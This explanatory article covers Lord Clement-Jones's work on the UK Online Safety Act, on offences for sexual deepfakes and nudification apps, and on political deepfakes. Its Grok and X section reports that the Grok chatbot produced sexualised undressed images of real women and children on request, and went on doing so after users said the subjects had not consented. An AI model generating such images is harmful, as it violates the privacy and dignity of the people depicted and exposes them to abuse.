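# Lord Clement-Jones on online safety, deepfakes and harms from generative AI

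## The Online Safety Act and Lord Clement-Jones's part in it

Tim Clement-Jones, Lord Clement-Jones, is a British lawyer and Liberal Democrat politician who speaks for his party on the digital economy in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He became a life peer in 1998. He held senior legal posts at London Weekend Television, Grand Metropolitan and the retail group Kingfisher. From 2011 to 2016 he was London managing partner of the law firm DLA Piper, where he is still a consultant. In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

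Lord Clement-Jones's work on online harm centres on the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK law that requires online services to assess and reduce certain harms to their users. He helped shape it in the Lords and has since attacked how ministers and the regulator put it into force. He now argues that Parliament must extend it to harms from generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

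### How the Act works

The Act covers search engines, sites that publish pornography and "user-to-user services", on which one user can encounter content that another has posted or generated there. User-to-user services include social networks, forums and messaging apps. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act and estimates that up to 100,000 services may be in scope.

Each user-to-user or search service must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and how its own design adds to that risk, then take proportionate measures. It must act against priority offences, which are crimes listed in the Act, without waiting for a report. A service that children are likely to use must carry out a separate assessment for them and protect them from some material that adults may lawfully see. The top category of this material includes pornography and content that encourages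 suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Bullying and content that incites hatred are in the category below.

Ofcom turns these general duties into codes of practice with recommended measures. A service that adopts those measures counts as having complied, an arrangement peers call the "safe harbour". It may choose other measures if they meet the duty. If a company fails to comply, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their support or internet providers to limit access.

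Some services have further duties, and the heaviest fall on "Category 1" services, which are those that meet thresholds set by ministers. They must give adults tools to avoid content such as suicide and self-harm material, keep to their own terms of service, protect journalism and publish transparency reports. Clement-Jones's longest dispute with the government was over which services belong in Category 1.

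### From a duty of care to the 2023 Act

Clement-Jones was an early supporter of regulation, with conditions. In its 2019 Online Harms White Paper, the government proposed a statutory "duty of care", a general obligation on platforms to look after their users. In a PoliticsHome article, *I welcome the Govt's intention to achieve cross party consensus*, he backed the idea and justified it by John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. He wanted Ofcom as the regulator, an ombudsman for users whose complaints a platform had rejected, and a statement of the law's aims in the Bill. He also thought the proposed scope was too wide because it included reader comments on news sites, and he warned against legislating before Parliament had settled what "harm" meant.

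He then sat on the joint committee of both Houses that examined the draft Bill and reported in December 2021. By the time the Bill reached the Lords in early 2023, the government had dropped the overarching duty of care and the rules on content that is legal but harmful to adults. In speeches collected in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate*, Clement-Jones called this "last-minute radical surgery", done to satisfy a few people in the governing party. He still supported the Bill. His tests for it included strong protection for children, power for Ofcom to examine algorithms, respect for privacy, and limits on ministers' power over the regulator. He proposed amendments to meet these tests, usually with peers from other parties.

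When the Lords began its detailed examination of the Bill, the Committee stage, in April 2023, the first amendment in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments* (2023) was a new clause setting out seven purposes. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who led on the Bill for Labour, signed it first and Clement-Jones second. The purposes included safety by design and a higher level of protection for children than for adults. The clause also required ministers and Ofcom to "have regard to the need to fulfil these purposes". Ministers had earlier told the joint committee that they agreed with its objectives but that regulating on the basis of them would give Ofcom "unprecedented power". Clement-Jones replied that with the duty of care gone, Ofcom and the courts would need the aims spelled out.

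He got about half of this. At Report, the later stage at which the Lords makes most of its changes, the government proposed its own introductory clause, which became section 1 of the Act. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments* (2023) for that stage shows his name beneath the minister's on the clause. Section 1 keeps safety by design and the higher standard for children, but only as things that the duties "seek to secure", and it omits the requirement for ministers and Ofcom to have regard to them.

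His campaign to restrain ministers ended in a similar compromise. The Bill allowed the Secretary of State to direct Ofcom to change a draft code, including for reasons of "public policy", which could mean almost anything. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, proposed replacing this power with an exchange of no more than two letters containing non-binding observations. UK Parliament's *Eighth Marshalled List of Amendments* (2023) lists Clement-Jones as a co-signatory. The government kept the power but narrowed it. The amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2023) for Report removed "public policy" and confined most directions to exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. Clement-Jones co-signed further limits, including a bar on issuing more directions than the original objective required. He also co-signed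 a government amendment giving Ofcom 18 months to submit its first codes.

One request from his first speech on the Bill became a government clause. He had supported bereaved families who wanted coroners to have access to a dead child's social media accounts. At Report stage he co-signed a minister's amendment on disclosing such data, and the larger services must now set out in their terms what parents can learn about how a child who has died used the service.

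#### Encryption

Clement-Jones tried to limit the Bill's reach over private messaging. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. Clause 110 of the Bill let Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse or terrorist material. He feared this would lead to continual surveillance.

His Amendment 14, with Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, would require services to meet the Bill's ordinary safety duties only so far as they could "without making fundamental changes to the nature of the service". The text gave weakening encryption as an example of such a change. A companion amendment, in UK Parliament's *Amendments to be moved in Committee of the Whole House*, applied the same rule to Ofcom's codes. Without these amendments, a service might have concluded from its own risk assessment that encryption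 was a danger it had to remove.

Clement-Jones could not attend the debate on 27 April 2023, so his party colleague Lord Allan of Hallam moved the amendment for him. Hansard's *Committee (3rd Day)* (2023) gives Allan's technical case. Social networks scan content on their own servers, but modern messaging apps mostly pass content from one phone to another, so a scan would have to take place on the user's device, which Allan called "a different beast in technical, legal and ethical terms". He thought mainstream services might leave the UK rather than accept it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's safety online, was closer to those who wanted more powers, but she backed a separate Clement-Jones amendment that would have made Ofcom weigh privacy and consider alternatives before it acted.

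The exemption did not make it into the Act. At Report stage, peers debated who should check Ofcom's orders, and the Liberal Democrats co-signed Labour amendments that would have involved a judge. Labour did not put them to a vote, although Open Rights Group, in *Disappointment as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats*, believed there were enough votes to pass them. The Lords instead accepted a government amendment requiring Ofcom to obtain a report from a "skilled person" first. At the Bill's final Lords stage, the minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, said that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible". Computing, in *Government quietly U turns to avoid big tech showdown*, interpreted this as a retreat, but it fell well short of what Clement-Jones had asked for. The power remains in the Act, and the safety of encryption depends on what Ofcom comes to regard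 as feasible.

### Size or risk

The joint committee had recommended basing regulation on risk, reach and business model as well as size. Clement-Jones took up the point in Committee, agreeing with Kidron that "small is not safe". The Bill instead required the Category 1 threshold to combine the number of users with a service's functionalities (what it lets users do), so a small site could never qualify. In *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) warned that this left out dedicated hate and harassment sites, and that some services might deliberately stay small to avoid the tougher rules.

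Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former Culture Secretary, proposed a one-word change so that the threshold could be based on size "or" functionality. Clement-Jones, Kidron and Stevenson supported her. The Lords voted for the change on 19 July 2023, and the government accepted it. In September, Parkinson told peers that ministers could now set a threshold by user numbers, functionalities or both.

Ministers then chose not to use the freedom they had gained. The regulations laid in December 2024 followed Ofcom's advice and offered two routes into Category 1:

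| Route | UK users | Features the service must have |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than 34 million | A system that recommends content to users |
| B | More than 7 million | A recommender system, and a way to forward or reshare other users' content |

Both routes into Category 1 require a minimum number of users, so a forum where a few thousand people discuss methods of suicide stays outside it, whatever happens on the forum. The forum does not have to publish transparency reports, offer adults tools to filter what they see, or meet the special duty to enforce its own terms of service.

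The forum still has the Act's core duties. It must assess the risk of illegal content and act on it, and name a senior person who answers for compliance. If children are likely to use the forum, it must also protect them from material that encourages suicide. It mainly avoids the Act's extra duties to protect adults from content that is harmful but lawful.

The dispute was over a sentence in Schedule 11 of the Act, which says ministers must take into account how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads on a service when they set the Category 1 threshold. In January 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that Category 1 was for large sites with many users. Six days later he wrote to Clement-Jones to correct himself. Vallance (2025) explained that Category 1 was about wide and rapid dissemination, so the threshold focused on large sites. The correction mattered because,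 after Morgan's amendment, the Act no longer made size a condition.

On 24 February 2025 Clement-Jones moved a regret amendment, which records the Lords' disapproval of secondary legislation without stopping it. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold...)* (2025), he said that ministers and Ofcom had ignored the clear will of Parliament, and that the thresholds had "signposted escape routes for bad actors". He named 4chan, 8chan and Telegram as platforms that would escape full oversight. He also argued that the thresholds caught the wrong services. Wikipedia has more than 7 million users a month, and as a Category 1 service it might have to let verified users stop unverified ones from editing their contributions, which would undermine the peer review it depends on.

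The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replied that the original Bill would have tied Category 1 to the risk of harm to adults. The previous government had removed that test along with the rules on legal but harmful content, and replaced it with a test of how content spreads. Ofcom's research showed that content spreads further as user numbers rise. She also said the Act did not allow the Secretary of State to delegate the choice of risky sites to coroners or Ofcom. She declined to publish the government's legal advice.

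Morgan replied that a minister who "must take into account" one factor is still free to weigh others. That seems the better reading, and Jones came close to conceding it. Under questioning she agreed that the Secretary of State had chosen to follow Ofcom's advice. She also acknowledged that a threshold with no user number was an option, objecting only that it was "not currently workable".

Her practical case was stronger. A site that exists to promote suicide will have no rule against promoting it, so a duty to enforce its own rules would achieve nothing. Filters help people who want to avoid such material, but the users of these forums seek it out. Ministers had also failed to find a definition that covered the dangerous sites without also covering hundreds of small and harmless ones. She preferred to rely on the core duties and on the task force Ofcom had set up for small but risky services.

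Clement-Jones overstated his case when he said that such platforms operate "with minimal oversight", since the duties on illegal content apply to all of them. But Jones did not address transparency reports, which would give Ofcom and the public some information even about a site whose operators had no good intentions. She also did not explain why the regulations had to rule out a risk-based route altogether, a question that Parkinson, by then in opposition, put to her directly.

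The amendment passed by 86 votes to 55. According to UK Parliament's division list for the regulations (2025), the 86 included 50 Liberal Democrats, 16 Conservatives, 12 crossbenchers and three Labour peers. Parkinson, the minister who had steered the original Bill through the Lords, voted with Clement-Jones. So did Stevenson, against his own party's government. The amendment added words of regret to the motion approving the regulations but did not stop their approval. Peers can reject regulations outright, though by convention they very rarely do.

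### The children's codes

Clement-Jones renewed his criticism on 30 October 2025, when the Lords debated his regret motion on Ofcom's codes for protecting children. He had tabled the motion in May. The codes had been in force for three months by the time of the debate, and he also regretted the delay.

In Hansard's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2025), he complained mainly that the codes deal with individual pieces of content and not with the designs that keep children looking at them. He listed endless scrolling, push notifications, loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents) and algorithms that favour whatever holds attention. For some harmful material, such as dangerous stunts, Ofcom asked platforms only to show it to children less often. He also objected that Ofcom had counted what compliance would cost businesses but had not estimated what online harm costs society, and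 that victims' groups felt it had not listened to them. The Molly Rose Foundation, set up after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, had said it had no confidence that the Act would prevent another death like hers.

Peers who spoke after him mostly agreed, though some of what they reported supported Ofcom. One said the codes had already greatly reduced the number of children who stumble on pornography. The same peer described Ofcom's new limits on live-streaming by under-18s, which switch off comments and screen capture but still let children broadcast. These limits partly addressed Clement-Jones's criticism that the codes neglected live-streaming. Another peer worried about overreach, because X and Reddit had blocked posts about Ukraine and Gaza, as well as parliamentary debates on grooming gangs, while trying to comply.

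Lord Russell of Liverpool pointed out a gap that Clement-Jones had wanted to close in 2019. The Act created no ombudsman, so a parent whose complaint a platform fails to resolve still has nowhere else to take it.

The minister answered that Ofcom had met its 18-month deadline, that it was measuring the codes' effects, and that safety by design was the government's first priority for the regulator. Clement-Jones thanked her for a "serious and comprehensive" reply and closed by discussing Parliament's oversight of Ofcom. The disagreement was largely about pace. Ofcom and the government treat the codes as a first version to build on, but Clement-Jones objects that the safe harbour gives a company little reason to do more than the current version recommends.

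The quality of the codes is also relevant to whether children should be on social media at all. Baroness Barran, a Conservative, said in the same debate that she and others wanted to raise the minimum age from 13 through a separate Bill on schools. The Department for Education had called that premature, partly because the children's codes were about to take effect. If the codes are as weak as Clement-Jones says, that is a much weaker reason to wait. His party has proposed film-style age ratings for social media, which would set a minimum age for each service.

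## Sexual deepfakes: making, requesting and sharing images without consent

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Clement-Jones told the Lords in December 2024, citing research by Security Hero, that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the pornographic ones featured women and girls.

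English law treats five acts separately: supplying a tool for making fake intimate images, asking for such an image, making it, sharing it and hosting it. The table applies all five to a hypothetical case in which a man copies a colleague's holiday photograph from her social media page and wants a nude version of it.

| Step | Law before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Law under that Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
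|---|---|---|
| A developer supplies a "nudification app", which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes | No specific offence | Offence, with up to three years in prison |
| The man asks someone on a forum to make the picture | No specific offence | Offence, even if nobody makes it |
| He makes the picture himself and keeps it | No specific offence | Offence, with up to six months in prison |
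| He sends it to friends | Offence, unless he reasonably believed she consented | Same offence |
| A social network hosts it | Duty to limit such images and remove them swiftly | Same duty, with a 48-hour limit once she reports the picture |

### From intent to consent

Sharing became a crime before making or requesting did. Under a 2015 law, prosecutors had to show that a person who shared an intimate image meant to cause distress. The Online Safety Act replaced this offence with ones based on consent, which also cover fabricated images. In October 2024 the government proposed adding the new offences to the Act's list of priority offences.

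Clement-Jones supported the change but wanted more. In the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Debate*, 2024), he asked why the law should require intent when creating a deepfake involves "activity that is clearly harmful". This objection no longer applied to sharing, since the minister had just explained that the new offences depended on consent. It was still relevant to making images, because the previous government had planned a creation offence that required intent, in a Bill that never became law.

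In that debate, Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, raised the separate problem of some websites abroad that ignore the Revenge Porn Helpline, which helps victims get images removed. The helpline succeeds in about 90% of cases. After a man was convicted of blackmailing 200 women, it removed 161,000 images, but 4,000 were still online three years later. A longer list of priority offences would do little to remove the remaining images.

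Owen had also introduced her own Bill to criminalise making a sexual deepfake or asking for one. Clement-Jones spoke for it on 13 December 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). He pointed out that a person could still legally make such an image if they did not share it or threaten to. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had found too little evidence of harm to justify banning images that nobody shared. Clement-Jones called this "too timid" and cited victims' distress, the threat to their reputations and the violation of their privacy. The privacy argument is the strongest because it applies even if the victim never finds out.

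He also welcomed the fact that prosecutors would not have to prove intention, agreeing with Baroness Kidron that requiring this would make the offence almost unenforceable. A defendant could say he had acted out of curiosity, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. When the justice minister, Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, continued to discuss intent, Clement-Jones interrupted to say that the whole debate had been about strict liability. Ponsonby said he had listened carefully but did not change the government's position.

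The government later gave way on most of this. It had planned to put the new offences in its Crime and Policing Bill but, according to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, moved them to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before the Lords. Under Part 7 of the resulting Act, *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally created the image, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. They do not have to prove a motive. This meets Clement-Jones's main objection but falls short of strict liability, since a man who reasonably but wrongly thought his partner had agreed would be acquitted.

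The requesting offence works in much the same way. It applies wherever in the world the person receiving the request is, so a man in Leeds who requests a picture from an overseas forum commits the offence. Prosecutors normally have six months to bring a case for less serious offences like these, but here they have up to three years, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence.

Both offences allow a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the defendant must prove. The argument for it is that prosecutors need not prove a motive, so without the defence the offences could cover a researcher who checks whether an AI model will produce such images, or an investigator who recreates one as evidence. But the Act does not define a reasonable excuse, so a defendant can try to argue that satire or a private joke is one. Parliament could have listed the acceptable purposes instead, as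 it did a year later in the offence for nudification tools, which has specific defences for crime investigation, the intelligence services and Ofcom. Ministers must review how the defence is working and publish the result within two years of the offences taking effect.

The penalties are light by international standards. Only magistrates' courts can try the English offences, whereas South Korea allows up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

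### Grok and X

The new offences had become law but were not yet in force when the largest British controversy over sexual deepfakes began. In late 2025 people discovered that Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, would undress people in photographs on request. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, described a "deluge" of such images, including some of children. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these images, 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women, Computer Weekly reported. These figures do not measure how many images were illegal, which depends on consent and on exactly what each picture revealed.

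Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. By then, X had limited image tools on the Grok account to paying subscribers (RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). X later said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

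Nine months later Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images and child abuse material. It had discovered that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, but X fixed this, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

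X's changes may not have worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

### The speech of 14 January 2026

Two days after Ofcom opened its case, the Lords debated a government statement on the Grok images. In his speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), Clement-Jones first asked why ministers had waited until women and children were "victimised on an industrial scale" to bring the creation offence into force, when they had been able to do so for months. Owen said that she and survivors had been asking ministers to do this since the Data Act became law in June 2025. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave neither of them a reason for the delay.

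Ministers had promised to act that week, but the offences took effect only on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *content moderation regulation in data use and access bill*. Criminal offences do not normally apply to earlier conduct, so people who had asked Grok to undress an adult in December or January could not be prosecuted under them. Anyone who reposted the result could still be prosecuted for sharing it.

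Clement-Jones then asked whether the police would investigate individuals while Ofcom investigated the company. His colleagues in the Commons also wanted the National Crime Agency to investigate X itself. Lloyd replied that people who shared such images should expect "the full extent of the law" and that victims should go to the police, but she left decisions on prosecution to the police and courts. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in October that anonymous accounts, difficulty accessing platforms' data and national borders could hinder prosecutions over Grok images.

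He next asked for compulsory hash matching, which Hansard printed as "hashtagging". A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. Platforms can compare new uploads with a shared list of hashes of victims' images and block copies. This spares victims from reporting the same picture to one site after another. It cannot stop a new deepfake until somebody finds it and adds its hash to the list. Owen had proposed a register of hashes and a 48-hour deadline for removing images, but the government had rejected both in December. Lloyd now said that ministers were looking at removal times in other countries, but made no promise on hashes.

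If X refused to comply, Clement-Jones also wanted Ofcom to be ready to use "business disruption measures", court orders that bind payment companies, advertisers and internet providers. Lloyd confirmed that Ofcom could apply for them but left the decision to the regulator. Ofcom can seek an interim order before it finishes a case, so it need not wait for the end of a long investigation. But the orders are for the most serious cases of continuing failure, and a court must find them proportionate. X's promise to change Grok, made public the day after the debate, would have made an order harder to justify.

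He said that creating and distributing these images had "nothing whatever to do with free speech", and that anyone who suggested otherwise was trying to shield platforms from their responsibilities. Lloyd agreed that the issues were "entirely separate". They are right about the images, since a ban on faking nude pictures of someone without her consent restricts very little that anyone needs to say. But some remedies, such as an order blocking X, would cut off a great deal of lawful speech, and the requirement of proportionality exists for such cases. Reports that ministers were considering a ban on X had already drawn a threat of retaliation from a US official.

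Viscount Camrose, who spoke for the Conservatives, supported the new offences and Ofcom's investigation but disagreed with Clement-Jones about X's paywall. Clement-Jones called it "the monetisation of abuse". X said that people who had to pay could not misuse the tool anonymously, which Camrose found "reasonably persuasive". The argument has some merit, since anonymity causes the police a lot of trouble. But identifying a customer after he has made the picture does not protect the woman in it, and X could have blocked such requests altogether, as it soon said it would.

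Camrose complained more broadly that nobody knew what the government intended to do about AI. It had promised legislation without giving a timetable, and had let reports of a ban on X circulate before softening its position. He thought this uncertainty left regulators reacting to each crisis. Clement-Jones said he was surprised to hear a Conservative make this case. His own party had long called for a general AI law with compulsory safety testing. Lloyd said most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that ministers would legislate when they found gaps.

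### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

Nudification apps were one such gap, and a ban was already going through Parliament. In the same debate, in Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026), a peer asked whether the ban would cover every app that could undress people or only those built solely for that purpose. Developers could easily escape a narrow ban by adding a second function. Lloyd said the ban would cover only tools designed specifically to make such images, not general-purpose AI.

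The final wording looks broader. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply something "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images, and the test is whether a reasonable person would see it that way. A nudification app is therefore unlikely to avoid the offence by adding a few photo filters. It is less certain whether the offence could ever cover a general chatbot such as Grok. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making images without consent, which would matter most to products with many legitimate uses. Managers who knowingly allow the offence can also be prosecuted. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 and covers British people and companies acting abroad, but foreign developers will be harder to reach.

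Baroness Bertin, a Conservative, had wanted to criminalise possession of these tools as well. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister Baroness Levitt replied that this would make little difference because people mostly use the tools online without possessing a copy.

By then the government had also changed its mind about Owen's proposals. The Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image, along with any copies they identify, within 48 hours of a report from the victim or someone acting for her. They can refuse if they conclude that the image is not intimate or that the report comes from someone else. If Ofcom orders a company to comply and it fails without a reasonable excuse, it commits a crime for which senior executives can be personally liable. Courts can order offenders to delete their copies. Owen had also wanted all higher-risk services to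 publish their removal times, but she withdrew her amendment after Levitt promised regulations on reporting.

Hash matching came mainly through Ofcom. In May 2026 it confirmed that its codes would recommend that platforms use the technology against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). The change was expected in the autumn, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to prepare. This gives Clement-Jones most of what he asked for, although measures in the codes are not compulsory. The national register that Owen wanted is less certain. The Act lets ministers set one up by regulations and require platforms to share hashes with it, but only after a study of how it should work.

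His other requests had mixed results. The creation offence is in force, and the nudification ban he welcomed is law. Ofcom's October update on X mentioned no application for a court order, and Lloyd had refused his request that the government use the platform less.

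## Political deepfakes, disinformation and elections

When the Online Safety Bill reached the Lords in February 2023, Clement-Jones said in a speech published by Parallel Parliament that Parliament needed to tackle misinformation "in due course", but "this may not be the Bill for it". One difficulty was that people knew little about which remedies worked against misinformation, including disinformation, which is false information spread with intent to deceive. He did want more done to improve media literacy, people's ability to judge what they see online, with specific objectives for both the government and Ofcom.

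A year later, with a general election approaching, he wanted much tougher action. Fakes of prime minister Rishi Sunak, then opposition leader Keir Starmer and London mayor Sadiq Khan had gone viral. In March 2024 he co-chaired an evidence session on deepfakes and democracy for APPG AI, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in AI (*Navigating Disinformation and Deep Fakes*, 2024). In April he joined a panel organised by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS (2024) quoted him as saying he was "moving towards the idea" of banning fakes "not just for pornography but for other purposes", and of holding AI developers responsible too. He said he was not a "mad regulator" and that regulation was not necessarily a "silver bullet".

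### His proposals in 2024

Clement-Jones made his fullest case against deepfakes on 24 April 2024, when he told peers that the only effective way to stop them was to ban them "at every stage, from production to distribution" (Hansard, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate*, 2024).

He had co-signed a proposal by Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition, for a new offence. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a person would commit the offence by sending AI-generated content that purported to be a genuine statement from a political figure. The sender had to intend to give the impression that the figure had said or done something "not based in fact". The offence would have protected office-holders, candidates and people who had announced they would stand, and carried up to five years in prison. It would also have become a priority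 offence under the Online Safety Act. Its title referred to "creating or sharing", but the text covered only sending, so making a fake without sending it would not have been an offence.

Clement-Jones's own amendments would have placed duties on companies. Developers of software that could make deepfakes would have had to build in safeguards, monitor how people used it and take reasonable steps to cut off those who misused it. Cloud computing companies would have had similar duties. Platforms would have needed policies to keep out illegal deepfakes and the tools for making them. Ofcom could have fined companies that failed to comply.

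One reason he gave for this approach was that a law against individuals would be "extremely difficult to enforce", because people who make deepfakes can stay anonymous. He also rejected digital watermarks (signals embedded in AI output to identify it) as a solution, citing a 2023 paper that found strong watermarking impossible. In a survey of about 1,200 BCS members, however, respondents considered public education and technical measures such as watermarks and labels the most effective remedies.

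The amendments also had weaknesses. One clause required developers to cut off anyone they suspected of making deepfakes, without specifying that the deepfakes had to be illegal. Read literally, it could have covered a film studio making an actor look younger, a use that the Labour peer Lord Leong described in the same debate. Developers also cannot easily monitor software that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

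Viscount Camrose, then the minister, rejected the proposals. He said that existing offences protected elections without impeding "robust political debate", and that Clement-Jones's scheme for companies posed significant risks to free expression. Clement-Jones withdrew his amendments, summing up his message to the government as "must try harder". On 8 May he asked again about liability for the software's suppliers. Camrose replied that ministers would not ban general-purpose tools but would consider acting against tools built for criminal deepfakes (Hansard, 2024). Parliament later legislated against nudification apps, but it has passed no equivalent for political fakes.

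The data protection Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the July 2024 election. Labour won, and Jones became a minister. Three months after proposing a new offence, she told peers on 30 July that the government was "still assessing the need for further legislation", according to Hansard's *AI Technology Regulations* (2024).

### Why a fake of a politician is often lawful

A sexual deepfake is illegal because the person shown did not consent to it, whether or not anybody believes it is real. Consent cannot be the test for political deepfakes, because cartoonists and impressionists have never needed permission from their targets. The existing rules are based instead on deception and its consequences, and each covers only some cases.

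In October 2025 a fake video appeared to show George Freeman, a Conservative MP and former AI minister, defecting to Reform UK. It spread widely on social media. Freeman reported it to the police, who said it did not meet the test for a crime. The table lists the main rules and the difficulty of applying each one to the video.

| Rule | What it covers | Difficulty in the Freeman case |
|---|---|---|
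| False communications offence | Sending information known to be false, with intent to cause its likely audience psychological or physical harm that is more than trivial | Misleading voters about an MP's party is not obviously harm of this kind |
| Foreign interference offence | Interference, including by deception, that is linked to a foreign state | Prosecutors would have to prove the link |
| Election offence of false statements | False statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, made to affect the result | Freeman was a sitting MP, with no general election under way |
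| Digital imprints | Labels on some online campaign material that show who is behind it | They do not show whether a video is genuine, and an anonymous faker can leave them off |
| Defamation | Publishing a false statement that seriously harms someone's reputation | Freeman would have to identify the maker and sue at his own expense |

The *Second reading briefing* from Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that the offence of false statements dates from an era of printed leaflets and that it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a "statement". The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, has called for the offence to be updated to cover digitally manipulated material. So has the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that examined the security of politicians and elections.

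Some political fakes are probably illegal already. In Britain, falsely claiming that a candidate has withdrawn is an election offence. In October 2025 a fake video showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the Irish presidential election, which she went on to win. A similar video of a British candidate, made to help a rival, might well break the law if the courts accepted that a video could be a statement. The Freeman video also misrepresented a politician's plans, but outside an election.

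The Online Safety Act does little to fill the gap, because its duties to remove content from adults' feeds mainly cover illegal content. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, concluded that only sexualised deepfakes of politicians would be likely to breach the Act. This is slightly overstated, since platforms must also act against foreign interference, but it is right about most domestic fakes. In July 2024 Jones assured peers that platforms would have to remove "illegal misinformation and disinformation" swiftly, but this did not cover lawful fakes. A large platform may ban these in its terms, and a Category 1 service must keep to its terms, but the Act does not require such a ban.

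Enforcement can also be too slow. When a peer asked in May 2024 what Ofcom would do if deepfakes appeared at the height of a campaign, Camrose said a government election unit would try to rebut them, and the government would not necessarily look to the regulator until afterwards. Even a clear offence might therefore not be prosecuted until long after people had voted.

### The Representation of the People Bill

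The government's Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16, gave campaigners a chance to change this. Before the government published the bill, PoliticsHome reported that about six MPs, including Freeman and Labour's Emily Darlington, were discussing deepfake amendments with a few peers.

Full Fact proposed in its briefing that ministers issue guidance on whether the existing election offences cover AI-generated material and that the Bill extend those offences if they do not. It also proposed that campaigners be required to label any material in which they had manipulated a political figure's voice or image, with civil penalties for failing to do so. The label would name the promoter and, unlike the digital imprint, tell voters that the content had been digitally altered.

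The Commons debated the Bill at report stage on 2 September 2026 (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026) and sent it to the Lords without a ban on political deepfakes. Full Fact complained in written evidence to MPs that key amendments on media literacy and online safety had failed because of the Bill's scope.

In the Lords debate on 30 November, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated video and audio of politicians and candidates. One, the Labour peer Baroness Hazarika, cited the Freeman and Connolly videos. According to Mortimer, ministers refused because they had no "reliable" way of telling what AI had made. The Bill was still before the Lords at the start of December, so peers could try to amend it. Clement-Jones's own detailed proposals on political deepfakes date from 2024.

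### Arguments over a ban

The ministers' objection is a good one against the offence that Jones and Clement-Jones proposed in 2024, which applied only to content "generated by artificial intelligence". Prosecutors would have had to prove that AI generated the content as well as that it was false. The offence would also have excluded deceptive videos made by simpler means. The barrister Alex Goodman, who argues that electoral law needs an urgent upgrade, gives the example of a 2019 video whose makers only had to slow down real footage of the American politician Nancy Pelosi to make her appear ill and slur her words.

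But Parliament could write an offence that did not mention AI. It could ban sharing a realistic recording that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something, if the person sharing it knows it is false and means to deceive voters. A court could then decide the case on ordinary evidence. Freeman, for example, could testify that he had not defected, so the court would not need detection software.

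Detection matters more if platforms have to remove fakes quickly. A politician caught on a genuine recording could call it a deepfake and demand its removal, and a platform might have only hours to decide. If it wrongly removed the recording, it would hide true information from voters just before an election. This risk is a stronger argument against compulsory removal than against prosecuting people who knowingly deceive.

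Satire is easier to protect than opponents of a ban sometimes suggest. The 2024 proposal applied only to fakes intended to make people believe them, so it would not have covered obvious parody. It also let ministers create exemptions, taking free speech into account. But some jokes work by fooling people at first, and a satirical clip can reach viewers who don't know where it came from. Full Fact wants any change to the law to protect satire and parody explicitly.

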